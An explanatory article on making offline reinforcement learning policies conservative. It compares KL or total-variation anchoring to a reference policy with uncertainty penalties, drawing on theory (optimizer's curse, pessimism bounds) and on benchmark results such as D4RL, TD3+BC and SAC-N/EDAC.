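# Anchoring to a trusted model or penalizing uncertainty: two ways to make learned AI policies conservative

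## Why learned policies fail outside their data, and the two penalties

In machine learning, a conservative policy is a decision rule that keeps to well-tested behavior even when some untested behavior is estimated to be better. Researchers want such policies because the usual training method, which estimates how good each action is and picks the one with the highest estimate, goes wrong where the estimates rest on little data. Most remedies use either anchoring or an uncertainty penalty. Anchoring penalizes or limits the distance between the new policy and a reference policy, which is existing behavior that people trust. An uncertainty penalty lowers each action's estimated value by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate.

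### Learning from a fixed record

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by maximizing a numerical score. At each step the program faces a *state*, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, and takes an *action*, such as prescribing a drug. A *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. The *reward* is the number an action earns immediately. The *value* of an action is the total reward expected from that point on if the policy makes all the later choices. A *dataset* is a list of past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state.

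Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from such records without any new trials, use medicine as one of their examples. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, so treatment histories may be all there is to learn from. The doctors' prescribing habits then make a natural reference policy. (Papers in this field usually call it the behavior policy; elsewhere it goes by base, baseline or initial policy.)

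A policy can only improve on the doctors by doing something they did rarely or never, so its training requires estimating how those actions would have turned out. Such actions, which the dataset covers thinly or not at all, are called off-distribution. A neural network fitted to the records will output a value for any drug at any dose, even where it has no data to keep the estimate accurate. If a program can act while it learns, it can correct an inflated estimate by trying the action, getting a lower reward than predicted, and lowering the estimate. It can't do this with a fixed dataset. The errors also spread, because the usual methods compute the value of today's action partly from the highest estimated value among tomorrow's possible actions, so one inflated estimate inflates the estimates for the steps that lead up to it.

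Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Kumar and colleagues that shows the damage. A standard algorithm learned from fixed data to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot's actual reward rose at first, then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes a sample that is too small.

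### The optimizer's curse

Learned policies fail partly because choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimates, which happens with any noisy estimates, not just those from neural networks. Suppose that 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and that someone takes one unbiased measurement of each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest measurement will be about 2.5 on average, but whoever picks that action expecting 2.5 gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with 3 equally good options and 1.54 with 10, and it continues to grow, ever more slowly, as the number of options increases.

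*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-line proof that holds for any unbiased estimates, whatever the true values. The option with the highest estimate (the pick) has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value at most as high. The pick's overestimate, its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's overestimate. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the noise, so the pick's overestimate averages zero or more.

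Real differences between the options soften the curse, but less than one might hope. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that article puts the expected disappointment at 0.54, with a 73% chance of picking the right option. The original article gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a decade of the journal *Management Science*. All but two evaluated their policies by fitting a model to data and using it to predict the benefits, a method prone to this bias.

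Learned policies are an especially bad case. The candidates are whole policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020, *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*). The least-tried actions also have the noisiest estimates, so they are overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

Systematic error is worse than noise. Training often maximizes a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designers want. One example is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's outputs. A proxy can err in the same direction every time it is measured, and strong selection will favor actions whose reward it overestimates. Over-optimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

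### The two objectives

Write $\hat r(a)$ for the estimated reward of action $a$, $\pi$ for the new policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. For a single decision, anchoring and the uncertainty penalty ask for the policies that maximize, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)-\kappa\,u(a)].$$

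The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}$ stands for the average over actions the policy chooses, and $u(a)$ estimates how far off $\hat r(a)$ may be. The designer picks $\beta$ and $\kappa$, which set the weights of the two penalties. In tasks with many steps, estimated values replace estimated rewards.

The right-hand objective reverses a common exploration method. A program that can run trials often adds a bonus to uncertain actions, because trying them yields information. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) subtract that bonus instead to get a method for fixed datasets. This subtraction is the usual way to implement pessimism, the principle of choosing the policy with the best plausible worst case.

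The left-hand objective requires a measure of distance between policies. Say doctors give drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and a new policy gives each to half. The density ratio of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference: 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for A, and 5 for B. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, and it can never exceed 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken over the new policy's own choices:

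$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

For the two drugs that is 0.5 ln 0.56 + 0.5 ln 5, or 0.51 nats (the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Direction matters; from the doctors to the new policy the figure is 0.37. The three measures can disagree a good deal about how far a policy has moved:

| Reference policy | New policy | Density ratio of B | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
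|---|---|---|---|---|
| B for 10% of patients | B for 50% | 5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| B for 10% of patients | always B | 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| B for 1 patient in 10,000 | always B | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.21 |

Between the last two rows, the density ratio grows a thousandfold but the KL divergence grows only fourfold. If the doctors never gave B, any policy that sometimes gave it would have an infinite KL divergence.

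The anchored objective has an exact solution, which is one reason for its popularity:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for $\hat r(a)$, which gives $\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\ln Z$, and substitute that into the objective. What remains is $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical policies, so nothing beats $\pi=\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through several fields. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists had it by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their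 own.

In the drug example, suppose the estimate for B is one point above the estimate for A. With $\beta=10$ the optimal policy gives B to 10.9% of patients, hardly more than the doctors do. With $\beta=0.455$ it gives B to half of them, and with $\beta=0.1$ to 99.96%. A very large $\beta$ returns the reference policy, and a very small one puts all the probability on the drug with the highest estimate, so the curse applies in full. A drug that the doctors never prescribe stays at zero for every $\beta$. Errors in the estimate enter the exponent, so overestimating an action by 2.3$\beta$ multiplies its odds by ten.

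The uncertainty-penalized objective has a simpler solution, which is to always take the action with the highest $\hat r(a)-\kappa\,u(a)$. The reference policy does not appear in this expression. If the records contain plenty of evidence on drug B, the new policy can switch to B completely, even if the doctors would find that unusual.

### Uncertainty from lack of data

The effect of the penalty depends on which kind of uncertainty $u$ measures. Statisticians call noise in the world aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance due to scarce data epistemic uncertainty. Jin and colleagues work through a case in which each reward equals the action's true average plus noise of variance 1. After $n$ tries of an action, the error of its measured average has variance $1/n$. After 10,000 tries, the measured average is therefore off by only about 0.01, but the next reward still has a standard deviation of 1.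 The penalty should track epistemic uncertainty. Penalizing the noise would steer the policy away from gambles even when their odds are well known, which may or may not suit the designer's taste for risk but wouldn't address bad estimates.

When there are few enough states and actions to list, $u(a)$ can simply be set proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(a)}$, where $n(a)$ is the number of tries, so a hundred times as much data cuts the penalty to a tenth. Buckman and colleagues point out that counts are no longer meaningful with neural networks, because an update at one state shifts the estimates at others. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The networks tend to agree where data are dense but extrapolate differently elsewhere, so the spread of their answers is used as $u$. *UNIQ* (2026),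 a recent offline method, subtracts $\kappa$ times such a spread from the estimated value of the next state. Buckman and colleagues object that ensembles lack a good theoretical motivation. That seems fair, because networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong way, which makes the spread small even though the error is large.

An example from Buckman and colleagues shows the kind of error both penalties are meant to correct. There are 1,000 actions, each returning a reward of 0 or 1. The first returns 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the other 999 returns 1 with probability 0.01. The dataset holds 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. About ten of the bad actions will have returned 1 on their only try, so their average is 1, while the good action's average is near 0.99. Picking the action with the highest average therefore almost always selects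 a bad one, since the chance that no bad action averages 1 is about 4 in 100,000.

A penalty based on counts fixes this. With $u=1/\sqrt{n}$, the good action scores about $0.99-0.01\kappa$ and a lucky bad action scores $1-\kappa$, so any $\kappa$ above roughly 0.01, however large, selects the good action. Buckman and colleagues use a high-probability lower bound on each average, which has much the same effect.

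Anchoring to the dataset's action frequencies (91% for the good action) also works for a range of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the anchored policy takes the good action 99.9% of the time. At $\beta=10$ it also copies the dataset's bad actions, taking one about 8% of the time. Below $\beta\approx0.0014$ it favors bad actions that looked good by luck. The comparison makes the uncertainty penalty look better than it would with neural networks, though, because it relies on exact counts, which they don't provide.

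### What each penalty needs

Anchoring needs a reference policy worth trusting. Suppose the dataset in the example instead held 10,000 tries of an action worth 0.01 and 100 tries of an action worth 0.99. A hundred tries is ample evidence that the second action is better, yet with $\beta=1$ the anchored policy takes it less than 3% of the time, and $\beta$ has to fall below about 0.21 before the policy takes it more than half the time. Levine and colleagues make the general point that the behavior policy, and every policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy one could learn from the same data.

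The uncertainty penalty needs a $u$ that is large where the errors are large. Jin and colleagues require that, with high probability, the penalty be at least as big as the estimation error for every state and action at once, which lets them bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. A large penalty is not enough if it is the same for every action. In the example of the 100 worthless actions, each measured once, $u$ is the same for all of them, so the penalty lowers every score equally and the same action is still chosen.

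The two penalties have different requirements, so one may be usable where the other is not. Designers of language models have a reference policy, the model before further training, but only rough estimates of uncertainty. A robotics team with logs from a clumsy controller may have good uncertainty estimates but no good reference policy. The cases, which range from robot control and impact measures to chatbots, can help test whether one penalty can replace the other in such situations and whether both can fail together. An action can be common enough under the reference policy to incur only a small KL penalty, and every member of an ensemble can overrate it for the same reason, so that neither penalty prevents the policy from choosing it.

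## A gridworld comparison, and a proof that anchoring is a crude uncertainty penalty

Buckman and colleagues, whose 1,000-action example appeared above, make the most direct argument that one penalty can replace the other. They derive anchoring from the uncertainty penalty by setting the uncertainty to its maximum everywhere, regardless of the data. If the derivation holds, any informative estimate of uncertainty should do better than anchoring, and anchoring is a stopgap for when nobody has such an estimate.

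### What one overestimate costs

Suppose a program estimates the value of every candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true value, $\hat J(\pi)$ for the estimate, $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the pick. The regret is the value lost by not picking the best policy. Buckman and colleagues prove that

$$\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret}}\;\le\;\min_\pi\Big(\underbrace{[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)]}_{\text{shortfall of }\pi}+\underbrace{[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)]}_{\text{underestimate of }\pi}\Big)+\underbrace{\max_\pi\,[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)]}_{\text{largest overestimate}}.$$

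The proof is short. For any policy $\pi$ at all, the regret equals

$$[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)]+[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)]+[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)].$$

The first bracket is the shortfall plus the underestimate. The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last one is at most the largest overestimate.

Underestimates do little harm because the minimum is small as long as one nearly optimal policy has an estimate that isn't much too low. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, and the program correctly estimates a second policy at 9. Even if it underestimates all the others by a large amount, the regret is at most 1. If we add a policy that is worth 0 but estimated at 12, the program picks it and the regret is 10. The bound is also 10, since the overestimated policy brings the minimum down to −2 and the largest overestimate is 12.

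Without a penalty, the largest overestimate stays small only if the dataset is informative about nearly every policy. Even a large set of expert records isn't enough, because it contains little about what other policies would do. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks tend to be close to this worst case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is too little data to evaluate most of them.

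### The two penalized equations

The tasks in the paper go on indefinitely, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. Without any penalty, the estimated value $V(s)$ of a state under policy $\pi$ solves

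$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the average reward in the dataset and $\hat P$ the observed frequency of each next state. Equations of this kind, with the unknown $V$ on both sides, go by the name of fixed-point equations. Abbreviate the right-hand side as $\hat B^\pi V(s)$. The two families of methods in the paper are then

$$\text{uncertainty-aware:}\quad V(s)=\hat B^\pi V(s)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,u(s,a),$$

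$$\text{proximal:}\quad V(s)=\hat B^\pi V(s)-\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}_s(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first is an uncertainty penalty and the second is anchoring. The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the dataset's action frequencies, and $\mathrm{TV}_s$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$.

$u(s,a)$ must bound the error of the bracketed estimate with high probability, as in the method of Jin and colleagues. A count-based penalty does so if its constant is large enough. For a task with 256 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.99$ and a 5% chance of failure, a standard inequality gives a penalty of about $215/\sqrt n$. An action with 100 tries then has $u\approx21$, and an action with four tries or fewer gets the maximum of 100.

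Because $V$ appears on both sides, the penalties add up over time. Write $U(\pi)$ for the total uncertainty of a policy, meaning the discounted sum of $u$ over the states and actions it would go through. Inserting the penalized estimates in the regret bound gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\min_\pi\Big([J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)]+(1+\alpha)\,U(\pi)\Big)+(1-\alpha)\max_\pi U(\pi).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the bound for the unpenalized method. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the maximum over all policies but counts the uncertainty of the one good policy twice.

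### Turning the first penalty into the second

The derivation starts from $U(\pi)$ and loosens it in steps. Let $U^{\text{ref}}(s')$ be the total uncertainty of following the reference policy from state $s'$ onward. The difference between the new policy's total uncertainty and the reference policy's is exactly the discounted sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of

$$\sum_a\big[\pi(a|s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\big]\Big[u(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,U^{\text{ref}}(s')\Big].$$

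Shifting probability from one action to another adds the uncertainty that follows the new action and removes the uncertainty that would have followed the old one.

Next, we drop the terms for actions that the new policy takes less often than the reference policy. Those terms are negative or zero, so dropping them cannot lower the sum.

Then replace $u$ with its largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. No error can be bigger than that, because all values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its discounted sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which replaces $U^{\text{ref}}$. The second bracket becomes

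$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every action. The remaining increases in probability add up to $\mathrm{TV}_s(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so each state contributes $\mathrm{TV}_s/(1-\gamma)^2$. The reference policy's own uncertainty is the same whichever new policy is under consideration, so leaving it out doesn't affect the choice. What remains is the anchoring penalty with $\alpha=1$.

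Buckman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware methods are strictly better, since one can always replace the trivial bound with a tighter one. I think this needs qualifying, because the order of the steps matters. If they had put $u=1/(1-\gamma)$ directly into the uncertainty penalty, every policy would have had the same total penalty, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the penalty would have had no effect. The preference for the reference policy comes from dropping the negative terms, which penalizes the new policy for actions it takes more often without crediting it for those it takes less often. Anchoring is therefore a loose upper bound on how much *more* uncertain a policy is than the reference policy. A tighter bound improves the worst-case guarantee, but a method with a worse guarantee can still do better on a particular task.

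The derivation also uses total variation, while many practical methods use the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, relates the two, so the argument strictly calls for a penalty on the square root of the KL divergence. A plain KL penalty punishes small departures from the reference policy less than the derivation requires.

### Why an anchored policy can stop at imitation

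The anchoring penalty contains no data counts. Moving a small probability $x$ from some action to the best one raises the estimated value by $x$ times the gap between the two actions, and raises the penalty by $\alpha x/(1-\gamma)^2$. The move is therefore worthwhile only if the gap is larger than $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. The optimal anchored policy drops every action that falls short of the best by more than this threshold, gives the freed probability to the best action, and takes the remaining actions exactly as often as the dataset does.

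More data makes the estimates of the gaps more accurate but doesn't change the threshold. If the threshold is 1 and 30% of the time the doctors choose a treatment that is 0.9 worse than the best one, the anchored policy will keep choosing that treatment 30% of the time. This is true even with infinitely many records, when an uncertainty penalty based on counts would have shrunk to zero.

The same threshold shows when anchoring reduces to imitation. No gap can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, the threshold is at least that large, so no gap exceeds it and the policy copies the dataset. With $\gamma=0.99$, this happens from $\alpha=0.01$ upward. But the derivation gives $\alpha=1$, where the threshold is 10,000 and the largest possible gap is 100. Anchoring at the strength the theory justifies is therefore just imitation. To improve on its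 data, an anchored policy has to use a much smaller $\alpha$, which leaves more of the overestimation term in the bound.

### The gridworld and the Atari-style games

Buckman and colleagues compared four methods on an 8-by-8 grid: imitation, no penalty, the uncertainty penalty and anchoring. At each step the program chose one of four directions, and with probability 0.2 it moved in a random direction instead. Each combination of square and direction had its own chance of yielding a reward of 1, drawn at random with a mean of 0.75. The results are averages over 1,000 trials.

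In the first experiment the dataset always held 2,000 transitions, about eight per square and direction if spread evenly, and the policy that collected them ranged from random to optimal. In the second, the collecting policy acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise, and the dataset grew from 1 transition to 200,000. The outcomes agreed qualitatively with what the theory predicts:

| Method | Does well when | As the dataset grows |
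|---|---|---|
| Imitation | the collecting policy is good | stays at the level of that policy |
| No penalty | the data cover nearly all policies | approaches the optimum |
| Uncertainty penalty | the data cover states that a near-optimal policy visits | approaches the optimum |
| Anchoring | imitation does well, with some improvement on it | stops short of the optimum |

The difference between the uncertainty penalty and imitation is clearest when a few expert demonstrations are mixed with many random moves. A policy trained by imitation copies the random moves too, but a policy trained with the uncertainty penalty still learns the expert's actions, because the random moves don't make the demonstrations less informative.

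Both penalties in the gridworld were far weaker than the theory prescribes. Buckman and colleagues folded the constants into $\alpha$ and chose $\alpha=1$ for both methods after a manual search. For anchoring, this corresponds to $\alpha=0.0001$ in the equation above, which is why their anchored policy could improve on imitation. The choice is slightly awkward because they object in the same paper to tuning $\alpha$, on the ground that it requires trying out policies in the environment, which learning from a fixed dataset rules out.

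They also ran neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Each dataset had 500,000 transitions, and the collecting policies ranged from near-optimal to random. The only penalized method they tested here was anchoring, with a second network trained to predict the dataset's actions as the reference policy. The unpenalized method did well on exploratory data and badly on near-optimal data, while imitation did better the closer the collecting policy was to optimal. Anchoring mostly combined the strengths of both, copying a near-optimal policy and improving somewhat on a more random one.

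Freeway was the exception. Anchoring barely improved on imitation there, even though the unpenalized method came close to optimal play for intermediate amounts of randomness. The paper doesn't explain why, but the threshold may have been too high. All four games used the same $\alpha$ of 0.25, which was tuned on a different game, Breakout. If most wrong moves in Freeway are worse than the right ones by less than that, the anchored policy would keep making them.

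I wouldn't put much weight on small differences in these games. Each result is an average of three trials, and performance varied widely from one update to the next, often peaking early and then crashing. More importantly, none of the runs used an uncertainty penalty, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty beats anchoring when neural networks are used. The evidence that it beats anchoring comes from the gridworld, where exact counts were available.

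### Data on one good policy

Coverage means how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Older guarantees for learning from fixed data required coverage of every policy, a condition that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls often overly restrictive in practice. With $\alpha=1$, the regret bound above needs only one good policy with low uncertainty. Jin and colleagues reach much the same result for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. If $u_h$ bounds the estimation errors at step $h$, the penalized policy satisfies

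$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[u_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the *best* policy would go through.

Their proof separates two sources of regret. One is the estimation error along the learned policy's own path, where the optimizer's curse occurs, and subtracting $u_h$ removes it. The other is the error along the best policy's path, which no method can remove. Jin and colleagues show this by proving a matching lower bound, up to factors of the problem's size, for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Data about other paths do not change the bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states the general result that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, whether or not that policy is optimal.

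How much of this one could get by just copying the data depends on how well the data cover what the best policy does. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this coverage by a number $C^*$. For each state-action pair, they take the share of time the best policy would spend there and divide it by the pair's share of the dataset; $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 if the best policy collected the data, and it grows as the data contain less of what that policy does. With a single state, $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the data, so it is 1.1 in the 1,000-action example and 101 in the earlier example with 10,000 tries of a bad action and 100 of a good one.

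For a single state, imitation here means taking the most frequent action in the data. If $C^*<2$, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and the chance that imitation picks a wrong action falls exponentially with the number of samples $N$. The uncertainty penalty has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. With $C^*=1.5$ and 100 samples, imitation loses at most 0.003 on average, while $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ is 0.12. When $C^*>2$, imitation can fail completely, and the uncertainty penalty's guarantee is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

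Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single weight on the uncertainty penalty achieves the best rate in both regimes. With a very light penalty, the method picks the action with the highest average reward. A very heavy penalty outweighs the measured rewards, so the method imitates the data by picking the action tried most often. Very heavy anchoring also leads to imitation, but the anchored policy copies all the action frequencies rather than taking only the most frequent action.

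This conflict goes away with two or more states and one decision in each. There, one setting of the uncertainty penalty achieves the best possible rate for every $C^*$, which is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

for $S$ states, leaving out logarithmic factors. With 10 states and 10,000 samples, this is 0.001 for expert data ($C^*=1$), as good as imitation, and about 0.033 for $C^*=2$. The user doesn't have to know $C^*$ in advance. For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved optimal dependence on the amount of data for nearly perfect data and for clearly imperfect data, and conjectured it for the range in between. Research on the number of samples required has since moved on, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the question as settled for methods that first estimate a model of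 the environment.

### What pessimism assumes about the data

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that these results make pessimism optimal. They study single-state problems and a rule that adds $c/\sqrt n$ to each action's average reward, where $n$ is the number of times the action was tried. A negative $c$ penalizes uncertain actions, and a positive $c$ favors them even though the learner cannot explore. For given numbers of tries, the penalty, the bonus and the plain average all have the same worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. This is because the worst case depends on the least-tried action, and no rule can reliably determine whether that action is good.

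Which rule does better depends on the problem. The penalty works well if at least one good action has been tried many times. The bonus works well if all the actions worse than some good one have been tried many times, because then an untried action is likely to be an improvement. Someone with thorough records of bad treatments and none of good ones would do better with the bonus.

This is a fair objection to the slogan "pessimism is optimal", but it gives little reason to avoid pessimism in practice. The penalty needs data on only one good action, while the bonus needs data on all the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues calculate that if a random subset of $k$ actions has plentiful data and the rest have one try each, the penalty has a better guarantee than the bonus with probability at least $1-1/k$, or 99% for 100 actions. The penalty's advantage should be even greater with records left by competent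 people. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is optimal under a different criterion, which weighs regret against how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues similarly compares regret with the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

### A prediction that anchoring would become obsolete

Buckman and colleagues therefore advised researchers not to focus on anchoring. They predicted that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would bring dramatic improvements and make existing anchored methods obsolete.

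They also conceded that no such estimates existed. The only uncertainty function that met the proofs' strict definition and could be computed for a neural network was the trivial one, so anchoring remained the only family of deep-learning methods with a theoretical justification. The prediction therefore depends on someone inventing such estimates. Later robot-control benchmarks compared anchoring with uncertainty penalties, but the penalties relied on ensembles, which lack the guarantee the argument assumes.

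## Robot-control benchmarks: imitation terms against ensembles

About a year after Buckman and colleagues predicted that anchoring would become obsolete, an ensemble-based uncertainty penalty beat the anchored methods on the most common robot-control benchmark. In 2023 an anchored method made up most of the difference with two value networks, while the ensembles needed 10 to 500. Almost all of that gain came from changes to the networks and their training, not from a better penalty, so the scores are a weaker test of the two penalties than they seem.

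### The benchmark and its data grades

*D4RL* (2020) is a collection of fixed datasets for learning without new trials. Most comparisons use its three simulated running robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Each robot comes with datasets of several grades:

- *random*: a policy that acts at random;
- *medium*: a partly trained policy, about a third as good as the expert;
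- *medium-replay*: everything recorded while the medium policy was in training;
- *full-replay*: everything recorded while the expert was in training;
- *medium-expert*: half medium data, half expert data;
- *expert*: a fully trained policy.

Results come as normalized scores. If $J_\pi$ is the average total reward of the learned policy, *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula as

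$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{J_\pi-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{random}}},$$

so 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches the expert. A policy that beats the expert scores above 100.

The datasets exist in several versions, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. The same algorithm with the same settings scored 99.5 on the first version of Hopper's medium data and 59.3 on a later one.

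### Anchoring in one line of code

That algorithm was TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built from TD3, a standard method for learning with trials. TD3 trains a value network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the value of action $a$ in state $s$, together with a policy network $\pi(s)$, which outputs an action that $Q$ rates highly. Fujimoto and Gu added the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one ("BC" stands for behavior cloning, or imitation). The policy now maximizes

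$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average }|Q|},$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha=2.5$. Dividing by the average $|Q|$ makes the trade-off independent of the scale of the rewards. Suppose a robot has one joint, whose command ranges from −1 to 1. Moving the command by 0.1 from the recorded one pays only if it raises the estimated value by more than 0.4% of the average value. Moving it by 1 pays only if the gain exceeds 40%.

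If the dataset contains several different actions for the same state, the squared distance pulls the policy toward their average. When half the records turn a joint fully one way and half turn it fully the other way, the average action leaves the joint still, which none of the records do. This may be part of why TD3+BC scored only 28.8 on a mixture of random and expert Walker2d data, where another method scored 100.3. It can't be the whole reason, because TD3+BC scored above 100 on the same mixture for the other two robots. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that Walker2d's expert data are hard to imitate.

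TD3+BC also mixes the two approaches. TD3 trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate as its training target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this reduces overestimation even before the imitation term is applied. The gap between the two estimates acts as a mild uncertainty penalty.

### The minimum over many networks

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, dropped the anchor and raised the number of value networks from two to $N$. Their starting point was SAC, a relative of TD3 whose policies are random and earn a small bonus for staying so. In the resulting method, SAC-N, every network learns to match the same target,

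$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a')-\beta\ln\pi(a'|s')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ the recorded next state and $a'$ an action that the current policy would take there. The last term is the bonus for randomness. The policy, in turn, favors actions whose lowest estimate is high.

Taking a minimum in effect subtracts an uncertainty penalty. If the $N$ estimates are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their minimum averages $m-c_N\sigma$, with $c_N$ about 0.56 for 2 networks, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. These are the same constants as in the optimizer's curse, because the lowest of $N$ noisy estimates falls, on average, as far below the mean as the highest rises above it. SAC-N is therefore the uncertainty penalty with $u=\sigma$ and $\kappa=c_N$.

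Ten networks were enough for HalfCheetah, but Hopper took 200 to 500. Since going from 10 to 500 only doubles $c_N$, An and colleagues looked for another cause and found that the networks were too similar. All of them fit the recorded actions, so they agree there. At a distance $k$ from a recorded action, in direction $w$, the variance of their estimates is approximately

$$k^2\,w^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_a Q_j)\,w,$$

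where $\nabla_a Q_j$ is the slope of network $j$'s estimate as the action changes. If all the slopes agree along some direction, the networks also agree about untested actions in that direction. The penalty there is close to zero, however wrong the estimates are. A very large ensemble makes up for this by brute force.

Their second method, EDAC, adds to the training loss a term proportional to the average similarity between the slopes of every pair of networks, measured at recorded actions. Training then pushes the slopes apart, so the networks' estimates spread out as one moves away from the data in any direction. EDAC needed 50 networks for Hopper and 10 for the other two robots.

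Adding the diversity term to an ensemble of 50 networks raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 7.3 to 101.6, and on expert data from 2.3 to 110.1. Without the term, the ensemble failed almost completely on these narrow datasets, which supports the worry that networks of the same design extrapolate in the same wrong way. On the replay datasets, whose actions are much more varied, five networks or fewer sufficed even without the term.

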